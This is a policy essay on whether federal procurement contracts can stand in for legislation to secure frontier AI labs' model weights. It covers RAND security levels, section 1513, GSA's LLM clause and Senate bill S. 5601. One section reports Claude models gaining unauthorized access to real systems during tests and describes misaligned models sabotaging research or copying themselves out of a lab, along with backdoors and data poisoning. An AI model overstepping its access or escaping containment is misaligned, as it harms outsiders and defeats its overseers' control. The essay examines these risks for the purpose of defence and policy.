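# Procurement contracts as a substitute for frontier AI security legislation

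## How governments regulate by contract and what security means for an AI lab

A government regulates by contract when it sets rules of conduct for firms through the terms on which it buys from them. The United States already does this with defense suppliers and cloud providers, and it has begun to do so with frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with legislation as a way to make labs more secure. The main difference is who has to comply. A law would cover every developer above some threshold of risk, while a purchasing condition would cover only those that want federal business. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, makes the same point in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, writing that such agreements, unlike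 statutes, "bind only the parties who signed them."

The sanctions also differ. Under the model law that Mitch and colleagues sketched, a regulator could inspect a lab, fine it on a rising scale and suspend its operations. Under their purchasing model, the heaviest penalty is losing authorization to sell to federal agencies. They rated the law "high" and the purchasing model "medium" for the security each would achieve, and rated the law worst for the burden on industry. The team based these judgments on seven existing compliance regimes and 17 interviews.

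### From policy to payment

A federal requirement starts with Congress or with an official who has authority over purchasing. In January 2026, for example, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo to the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War). The memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Tillipman reads this language as effectively removing any vendor restriction that the law does not impose. Such a memo instructs officials, but it creates no duty for a company until its language appears in a contract.

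Security requirements usually enter contracts through an acquisition regulation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's main rulebook for buying. Agencies add their own supplements, such as the DFARS at the Defense Department and the GSAR at the General Services Administration, which does much of the buying for civilian agencies. These rulebooks contain clauses, the standard terms that officials put in solicitations and contracts. Writing a new clause through formal rulemaking is slow. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity, began with a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 and took years to roll out. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) compares this to section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, which starts the same process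 for AI security. An agency that needs to act sooner can issue a class deviation, an authorised departure from the regulations for a whole class of contracts, which can take effect before the rulemaking.

The clause next appears in a solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. A company that bids is offering to work on those terms, and the clause binds the winner once the contract is awarded. Flow-down terms often require the contractor to put the same clause into its agreements with subcontractors and suppliers. This matters for AI because a lab may be a supplier to the contractor. For example, Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified networks through Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir.

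The company must then show that it complies. Under CMMC, a contractor either assesses itself or has an outside party do it, depending on the level the contract requires. According to the National Law Review, the two upper levels now apply to many AI development environments because their training data include controlled unclassified information (government information that is sensitive but not classified).

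A false assurance becomes expensive once the company bills the government. The False Claims Act lets the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, recover treble damages from those who bill it falsely. Statements about a product in a proposal, white paper or progress report can all support such a case, especially where payment depends on milestones. For a security clause, this is the nearest equivalent of a regulator's fine. More simply, the government can also order changes to the work or terminate the contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

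All of this describes a contract under the FAR. An other transaction is a Defense Department agreement outside the FAR, and the parties largely negotiate its terms themselves. Under a FAR contract, a company that disputes the government's conduct must typically keep working and seek relief afterwards, usually money, under the Contract Disputes Act. That act does not govern other transactions, so termination rights, dispute procedures and remedies exist only if the parties wrote them in. Security terms also apply only if the parties include them. The two-year prototype agreement that the Defense Department awarded to Anthropic in July 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million, was an other transaction. When OpenAI announced its own deal with the department in February 2026, it did not say which kind of agreement it had signed. Tillipman points out that outsiders therefore could not tell which of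 its promised limits were enforceable.

### Two senses of government by contract

The phrase "government by contract" covers two practices that raise different problems. In the first, the government pays private firms to do its work. In *The Contracting State*, the legal scholar Jody Freeman examines nursing homes, Medicaid managed care and private prisons, where the worry is that a company performing a public function may escape the rules that bind a public agency. In the second, the government uses an agreement to change how a firm behaves. Freeman calls these agreements "regulatory contracts", by which she mainly means deals in which an agency negotiates standards with the firms it has power to regulate. A firm may accept requirements in such a deal that would otherwise not apply to it, or that nobody could enforce against it.

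Buying AI on condition that the seller secures its systems belongs with the second practice, though it is not quite what Freeman had in mind. The agency is a customer that offers revenue as the inducement, and it may have no regulatory power over the lab. A single contract can serve both purposes, since a lab that analyses intelligence for the military is performing public work under terms that also govern its conduct. The purchase matters for AI security because of its effect on the seller.

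### What a frontier lab has to protect

Most of the discussion concerns model weights, the trained numerical parameters of an AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief who copies them avoids the work of training a leading model, which takes enormous computing power, a vast body of data and considerable ingenuity. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories, including exploiting unpatched software, phishing for passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers and armed break-in. A lab that is well defended against some of these can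 still lose its weights through another.

Training code and methods are harder to secure than model weights. A lab can keep the weights, a very large file, in a few places, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, as RAND observed in a later report on algorithmic insights. A rival can also imitate a model by training a new one on its answers, a technique called distillation, which guarding the servers that hold the weights does not prevent. Anthropic accuses the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

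The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that employees, whether disgruntled, bribed, blackmailed or planted, were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about many exotic attacks.

RAND's 2024 study dealt only with theft, but later documents also cover tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, is meant to protect the integrity of models as well as their secrecy. An attacker can change what a model does without stealing its weights, by poisoning the training data or planting a hidden backdoor. The draft requires labs to isolate outside data until they have screened it, but describes reliable detection of poisoned data as an unsolved research problem. Anthropic's proposed framework for a federal law (2026) also includes both theft and malicious modification of weights in its definition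 of a critical safety incident.

Finally, a lab has to guard against its own models. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab, as a distinct form of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorized actions online. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards in all these cases, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. They do show that a containment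 failure can harm people who have no dealings with the lab.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale in RAND's 2024 report is still the common standard for measuring an AI lab's security. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each way of obtaining the model weights would be for each class. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs to stop the corresponding class. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

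| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds | Government standard in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Basic stage of the federal "zero trust" model |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | NIST's framework for secure software development |
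| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program, two independent security layers | NIST SP 800-171; later, CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of data output, four independent layers | FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for federal cloud services |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network for the weights, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

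The right-hand column connects the scale to procurement, because federal contractors already know several of the standards in it. In RAND's benchmark, however, each standard is only one item among dozens. A lab could pass a CMMC Level 3 assessment and still fall short of SL3 if too many employees could copy the weights. RAND also warned that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. A contract clause that required "SL4" would therefore be subject to the same disagreement about how much protection the measures provide.

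### The levels labs have reached

Outside estimates in 2026 put the leading labs around the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published after Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, calls their security "broadly equivalent" to SL3. This is one analyst's judgment, not based on a check of individual measures. The essay credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved software to run, and with partial progress on another, limiting outgoing data. Anthropic enforces those limits in the network, while RAND asked for hardware enforcement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

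Labs carefully limit their own security claims. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company's standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines "most" to include criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but only those state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover a state that builds a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

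Lapses have occurred below that bar. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorized group used an outside contractor's access to reach the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained a breach through a vendor's contractors, apparently the same one, within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any weights. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters, a gap that bears more directly on insiders.

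SL5 is still some way off. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet and that labs would probably need help from the national security community. The task force behind the *SL5 Standard* wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft would keep model weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection, which might rule out training a model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without classified contracts or new legal authority. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments. It aims to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027.

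### Why one lab's lapse harms outsiders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because RAND's interviewees said that the great majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND did, however, count at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model that was among the most capable of its day leaked permanently onto the internet.

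The argument for a general rule rests on the consequences of theft. A lab that keeps its weights can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but a thief can strip out the safeguards and has no reputation or license to lose. If the thief is a criminal who then publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and no one can recall it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gives the possibility of criminals publishing weights as its reason for wanting SL3 even for current models. The lab loses its investment, but people harmed by later use of the model may never have heard of the lab, and no contract gives them a say in how well it guards its servers.

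Mitch and colleagues argue that AI labs in a race have a motive to spend less on security than the public would want, even though they have selfish reasons to protect expensive property. A lab bears the whole cost and delay of better security but only part of the damage from a breach. The motive is stronger if a lab suspects its competitors of underspending too. Guarding a model's weights achieves nothing once the developer has released them to the public, so a security rule only makes sense for models more dangerous than those already free to download.

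Contract conditions are an imperfect way to secure model weights, even at a lab that accepts them. The Defense Department's existing cybersecurity clause protects defense information held by the contractor, and CMMC assessments center on the systems that handle that information. A lab could in principle satisfy both while keeping the weights of its most capable unreleased model on a separate cluster that no assessor had examined. To cover those weights, the government would have to write a clause about the lab's own property, and a lab that found the terms too burdensome could decline to bid.

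## What federal contracts now require of AI developers

In December 2025, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directed the Secretary of Defense to develop security standards for the AI systems the department acquires and to impose them on contractors. (The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the yearly law that sets defense policy.) The standards would cover the lab's own property, but eleven months later no contract clause imposing them appears to be public. GSA has an AI clause in force, but it protects the government's data. A Senate bill would make large defense contractors report how they guard their model weights. The AI terms that apply to the most agencies concern political bias in a model's answers, not security.

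### Section 1513 and the lab's own property

Section 1513 applies to more of a lab's internal work than earlier contract rules because it defines the covered technology more broadly. Its definition includes any AI system that the department acquires and every component involved in developing and deploying it, such as source code, model weights, training data, methods, algorithms, and evaluation software.

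The definition covers only systems the department has acquired, so it excludes a model that a lab keeps to itself. The act does not define "acquired", which could matter where the department pays for access to a model that stays on the lab's servers. A lab might argue that the department had bought a service rather than acquired a system. That reading seems weak, because the act also covers companies that only store or host the technology, and there would be little point in naming model weights if the rule applied only when a lab handed them over.

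Once the framework exists, the Secretary must amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow it. The requirements will apply to any company with a "contract or other agreement" to develop, deploy, store or host covered technology. The words "or other agreement" matter because a DFARS amendment would not apply to other transactions, such as Anthropic's 2025 award. For those, the department would have to write the requirements into the agreements it negotiates, which "other similar action" seems to allow.

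The framework has to address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its wording on insiders covers only risks to and from the Defense Department's workforce, whereas the experts RAND consulted were worried about employees of the labs. The list is not exhaustive, and theft could include a lab employee copying weights. The department could therefore require labs to vet their staff, but Congress did not explicitly tell it to.

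Congress said the framework's purpose was to reduce risks to the department. It also told the department to make security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of someone stealing or tampering with the technology. This second test is broader because the department could count harm beyond its own networks when it decides how much protection to demand. For example, a stolen model might help a hostile state attack a power company without harming the department's networks.

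The act gives priority to the most capable AI systems, which may interest attackers most. For these, the strictest tier must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". That legal category includes federal systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information, whose defenses vary. At the upper end, the requirement would mean something like RAND's SL5, with its Top Secret standard of protection. The department could set a lighter tier by comparing labs with a less heavily defended system, and the word "similar" gives it further discretion. The leading labs are now at about SL3 by outside estimates, so the department's choice would determine whether they had to add some controls or move their best models onto isolated networks.

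The department must build on existing standards as far as it can, including the NIST 800 series of security publications and CMMC. Where feasible, any extra requirements should suit all of the department's software, though they may include parts written for highly capable AI. Contractors would then have fewer new rules to learn, but some of the measures RAND recommended make sense only for model weights. For example, limiting how fast data can leave a server works because weights are very large files that take time to copy. A framework of mostly general software rules could leave such measures out.

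Congress also required the Secretary to weigh reducing security risks against slowing AI development, but did not specify how to balance the two. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the research group LawAI, reads the provision as at least as concerned with security as with speed. They still expect the department to lean toward speed, citing Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo, which contains the line "speed wins". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal comment on that memo, notes that the memo describes testing, system authorizations and contracting processes as blockers and sets up a Barrier Removal Board to waive them. Officials who wrote a demanding framework would be working against their department's stated priorities.

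Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the act also sets no deadline for either the framework or the security requirements. It does require a status update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, and the framework must contain a plan with timelines, funding and ways to measure progress. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as forthcoming, and neither a framework nor a DFARS rule under section 1513 appears to have become public by late November. The Department of Defense may have made progress in private, since the update goes to committees and the act does not require anyone to publish it. Meanwhile, CMMC, the scheme that Congress told the department to extend, has stalled. The department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a class deviation on information security,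 cites a memo of July 13 that suspends the move to CMMC's second phase.

For now, section 1513 and several related provisions put duties on the Secretary of Defense and none on any AI company. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for the AI it uses. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers). Congress also asked for a report by August 31, 2026 on gaps in the department's defenses and any further legal authority it needs. The policy could eventually shape contracts, but section 1512 does not order the department to impose anything on suppliers.

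The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes other provisions. Section 6601 requires the director of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. This threat most worries people who study weight security, but the guidance is not binding. Section 1532 restricts purchasing directly by forbidding the department to use or acquire AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research. Section 1533 creates a team to set standards for assessing AI models, including their security. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the standards are due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people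 in the department use it each year, so a very powerful model with few users could avoid mandatory assessment.

### GSA's clause for language models

GSA's clause is narrower than section 1513 but is already in effect. Clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", began to apply on October 19, 2026 as a class deviation. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations and resulting contracts, and that contracting officers may add it to older ones. GSA will also update the Federal Supply Schedule, its catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order, through mass modifications. It has promised formal rulemaking with public comment later.

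The final clause, which is milder than two earlier drafts, applies if two conditions are met, according to Mondaq (2026). The LLM must be a "material feature" of what the government is buying, and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it. The clause therefore does not cover a contractor that uses a chatbot for its own bookkeeping, even if some government data passes through, or the seller of a product in which the LLM plays only an incidental part.

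Most of the duties concern how contractors handle government data. A contractor may generally store or process the data only on agreed premises or in cloud services authorized under FedRAMP, the federal program for vetting cloud providers, unless the contracting officer consents in writing to an alternative. It must keep the data logically separate from other customers' data, delete it securely when the contract ends, and not train models on it without express permission. The government owns its data and anything custom-built for it, while the contractor retains ownership of its models. The clause overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, so the contractor cannot avoid these duties through its standard terms of service.

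The contractor must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until the incident is resolved. It must also report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining actual knowledge of it. Companies with FedRAMP authorization can reuse the reports they already file for that program if they contain substantially the same information and reach the contracting officer at the same time.

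The supplier checks are looser, requiring a contractor to use best efforts to investigate the subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the system. The contractor must also favor systems developed and run in the United States as far as it can, and disclose whether anyone has modified the model at the request of a foreign government. The clause also requires a commercially reasonable way for officials to oversee the model and intervene. If the model works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps the system records.

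The clause's duties flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, but only to the extent that they handle government data. A cloud company might license a frontier lab's model, run it on its own FedRAMP-authorized servers and sell it to an agency. If the lab never handles the agency's data, most of the duties would seem to apply only to the cloud company. The lab might only have to answer the cloud company's questions under the clause, even though it built the model and holds the original weights.

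Even a lab that sells directly to an agency has little duty under the clause to protect its weights. The reporting rule covers incidents that affect an LLM used for the contract and "may affect the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of Government Data". Copying the weights from a training cluster would not normally affect the agency's data, so the lab could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. If the agency had allowed the lab to train a special version of the model on government data, however, the stolen weights might reveal some of that data. Tampering fits the rule more easily than theft because the model's answers count as government data, and a hidden backdoor that corrupted them would affect the data's integrity.

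The storage rules may still protect some weights by accident. A server that runs a model holds a copy of its weights, so any security that FedRAMP requires for the server also protects that copy. But a lab keeps other copies for research and training, and an attacker can steal whichever copy is least protected.

A lab that breaks the rules mostly faces the penalties of ordinary contract law. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before GSA could terminate a contract for cause, though the final clause may not keep that protection. The False Claims Act could also apply.

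### S. 5601 and the reporting of security failures

A bill now in the Senate comes closer to what securing model weights requires. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover a company only if it has, or is seeking, Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or use a model from a company that did. Spending by affiliated companies counts toward the $1 billion.

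The leading labs would probably meet this test. In 2025 the department announced contracts with four of them worth up to $200 million each. Whether the bill covers a given lab could depend on whether the $100 million threshold refers to the contract's ceiling or to money actually committed. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, also lists eight companies that signed agreements in May 2026 to deploy AI on classified networks. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, which remains in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of Claude. The bill would also cover companies that build products on other firms' models, as Palantir does. Such a company might have to report on how weights it does not hold are protected.

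Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue regulations requiring these contractors to report on their security. The reports would cover staff vetting, insider threats, access controls, supply chains and how contractors protect models and weights from theft and tampering. Contractors would also have to disclose who has access to the weights and report known or suspected incidents such as espionage, sabotage and unauthorized access. A company would have to submit all this with its bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

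The bill has separate deadlines for urgent news:

- A contractor would have 72 hours from discovery to tell the department about an incident that poses an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights.
- The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers.
- For a vulnerability in a model, or worrying behavior by it, the contractor would have seven days from the point at which it discovers that the problem is material.

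Unlike the GSA clause, these duties apply even when no government data is harmed. Vincent reports that contractors would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous action nobody had asked for. This language seems meant to cover events like Anthropic's three incidents of unauthorized access, described earlier. The notice system grew out of *S. 4656* (2026), a bill Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June.

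From these accounts, S. 5601 does not appear to set a minimum level of security. The Secretary would issue guidance on reducing insider threats, but companies could ignore it. A contractor could comply even if all its employees could copy its best model, as long as it disclosed this truthfully. The department could then refuse to buy from that company or demand improvements first. Banks told DefenseScoop that the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats", which is a fair description if someone acts on the reports. False certifications might expose a contractor to liability under the False Claims Act, although neither account mentions a penalty specific to the bill.

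The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors' best chance is probably to add its provisions to the next defense authorization act.

### Security terms in the fiscal 2027 defense act

The fiscal 2027 act is not yet final. Congress was still negotiating it on November 28, 2026, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) calls the bill's future uncertain as Republicans try to finish their priorities before handing over control. The main disputes concern total spending and possible military action against Iran, but a delay to the bill would also delay its AI provisions.

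Several proposals could still add security terms. The House Armed Services Committee has published a subcommittee draft that includes a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a reportable vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness that could materially affect a mission, create safety risks or lead to unauthorized behavior. The draft leaves unclear who would have to report. It provides for protected disclosures by contractors and by subcontractors at any tier, which would help an engineer who wanted to reveal a weakness but would not require the engineer's employer to reveal it. The draft also contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

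Parts of S. 5601 had also appeared earlier in the year. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that would require voluntary guidance on insider threats for "covered artificial intelligence contractors", the term the Senate bill uses. In the Fox interview *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described legislation within the defense act that would require the government's AI contractors to report potential insider threats. The Congressional Record contains a Senate amendment by Banks and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on collaboration against adversarial threats and AI security risks. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which means it had been filed for possible consideration but not adopted.

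Voluntary guidance, incident reporting and collaboration would all give the government more information about AI security, but none would require a lab to reach a particular security level. If the final act contained only these, section 1513 would remain the main legal basis for a binding contract standard on model weights, and the department would still decide the timing.

### "Unbiased AI" terms

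The government has moved faster on contract terms about what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agencies on how to buy, followed with memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo requires every new solicitation or order for an LLM to include contract terms on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favor of an ideological position.

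OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Where practicable, agencies must also add the terms to existing LLM contracts before exercising an option to extend them. This gives agencies leverage, because a company that wants the extension has a reason to accept the change. The Department of Energy (2026) incorporated the memo into its contracting policy in May.

The Defense Department issued its version in October 2026. MeriTalk reports that the guidance has three attachments: one for choosing which documents to request from a vendor, one with standard language for solicitations and one with contract provisions. Officials can adapt the wording to each purchase. The department may ask for acceptable use policies, model documentation and, depending on the risk, information about training, evaluations and safeguards. The requirements extend to subcontractors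 that help provide the AI. A contractor that receives written notice of an apparently biased output has 15 business days to respond.

The templates treat compliance as a material requirement, so the department has contractual grounds to act when a vendor fails to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, where the government must show that a false statement was capable of influencing payment. GSA's softer clause on the same subject requires reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

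A weight-security clause would reach companies the same way. The bias terms do not protect model weights, though a vendor might have to describe some safeguards in its paperwork. The terms also have gaps where security matters most. Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* notes that M-26-04 excludes models on national security systems, open-source models and models that contractors use incidentally for administration.

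Bias terms are easier to write than security terms, so the difference in pace does not prove that the government cares more about bias than about theft. An official can read a model's answer and complain about it, but a customer cannot see how a lab guards its servers. A security clause needs a technical standard and people qualified to check compliance. Still, agencies had general contract terms on bias within months of OMB's memo, without any new statute. Section 1513 has been law for almost as long as that memo has existed, but there is no published standard under it yet.

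### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Instrument | Legal status | Firms covered | Assets protected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | Law; no framework or DFARS rule apparently public | Companies with any Defense Department agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI that it acquires | Acquired AI systems, including their weights, code, methods and training data | None yet; contract remedies once a clause exists |
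| Section 1512 of the same act | Law; orders an internal policy | None directly | AI systems that the Defense Department uses | None for companies |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | In force as a class deviation; rulemaking to follow | Sellers of products in which an LLM is a material feature, and subcontractors that handle government data | Government data, including the model's answers | Contract remedies, including termination; False Claims Act liability for false assurances |
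| S. 5601 | Bill in committee | AI contractors that meet the $100 million contract test and the $1 billion research test | Models, weights and the systems around them, through reporting only | No specific penalty reported; False Claims Act liability possible for false certifications |
| House draft program for AI incident reporting | Proposal for the fiscal 2027 act | Unclear | The Defense Department's AI systems and missions | Unclear |
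| OMB memo M-26-04 and the Defense Department templates | In force as policy; binding on a company through its contract | Sellers of LLMs to federal agencies, with exceptions | None; the terms govern a model's answers | Corrective action, then contract remedies, including termination |

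## The case for using purchasing power

Some supporters of security terms in federal contracts claim that contracts can make frontier labs secure enough that a law binding every developer is unnecessary. Others make the weaker claim that contracts are the best tool available until Congress passes such a law, and they can campaign for legislation at the same time.

The stronger view is easier to find in federal policy than in a published argument. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House also issued a national security memorandum that month with provisions on vendor control and contract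 accountability, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). If the administration will not license labs, contracts are the most obvious remaining way to bind them. Officials could defend relying on contracts as a temporary arrangement, but anyone who wants to make it permanent has to show that contracts are enough.

The weaker view has more open supporters. Vincent describes S. 5601, the Senate bill on reporting by AI contractors, as a use of the Defense Department's purchasing power ahead of wider federal regulation. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for both procurement conditions and legislation. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the group wanted agencies to withhold contracts from companies that failed a government review of their models. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent office in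 the Commerce Department to enforce the requirements. The review would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

That review concerns what a model could help an attacker do, and covers little of how well the lab guards the weights. The reasoning in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) is still relevant to security terms. The letter recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities now come from a mix of base models, computing power and the software built around them. A contract suits this approach because it already binds a company.

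### The sponsors' reasons

The two sponsors of S. 5601 have different concerns. Jim Banks is mainly worried about espionage. In October 2026 he wrote to Hegseth and to Russell Vought, the director of OMB, that a malicious insider at a lab could reveal how the military uses AI, steal model weights or plant a backdoor in a defense system. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer who stole confidential AI technology to benefit businesses in China. Banks accepted that the leading labs have internal security programs, but argued that private industry could not deal with the threat alone. He identified no new case of spying at the department's AI suppliers in his letter.

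Senator Kirsten Gillibrand is also worried about how the Pentagon itself uses AI. She told DefenseScoop that it was moving toward deploying very powerful technology "without commonsense guardrails in place". Her June bill, S. 4656, would forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026).

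Both senators want the department to know more about the companies it depends on, and a customer can reasonably ask for that whatever its views on regulation. This may be why a Republican and a Democrat could agree on binding duties for AI companies while the president opposes licensing. But their reasons concern only the department's own exposure, so they don't justify securing a lab that sells nothing to the military.

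### Speed and fit

Speed is the simplest argument for contracts. An agency can put a new term into its next solicitation under authority it already has, while a general law needs both chambers and the president. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for review before release. The bill is in committee, and this Congress has only weeks left. GSA took about four months to go from its June draft to an AI clause in force.

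Freeman points out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, exempts government contracts from its public notice-and-comment requirement. (Agencies still seek comment on permanent procurement rules.) But existing authority helps only if officials use it, and they have not yet issued a clause under section 1513.

Contracts can also fit a particular company better than a general rule can. Seidenfeld (2000), in *An Apology for Administrative Law in the Contracting State*, gives the example of industrial plants. A rule for all plants of one kind ignores differences in design and location, whereas an agreement with one operator can account for them. An agency could write a separate rule for each plant without asking the operator, but it would need detailed information that the operator holds. The operator is more likely to share that information if it can refuse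 the final terms.

AI labs differ in ways that matter for security. One may train its models in its own buildings, another may use rented data centers, and a third may give outside contractors access to unreleased models. A statute would have to cover all three with general language or leave the details to a regulator. A contracting officer could ask each lab to fix its own weakest point. But officials would need to understand each lab well enough to identify that point, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether one company got easier terms than another.

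Supporters add that the parties can revise a contract as threats change, but this depends on its terms. Freeman describes agreements under which the Fish and Wildlife Service lets a developer harm some protected animals in return for a conservation plan. Under its "no surprises" policy, the Service promised not to impose further burdens if circumstances changed. Developers valued the certainty, but a similar promise to an AI lab would leave the government with outdated protection when attackers found a new method. A short contract avoids this problem because the agency can change the terms at renewal.

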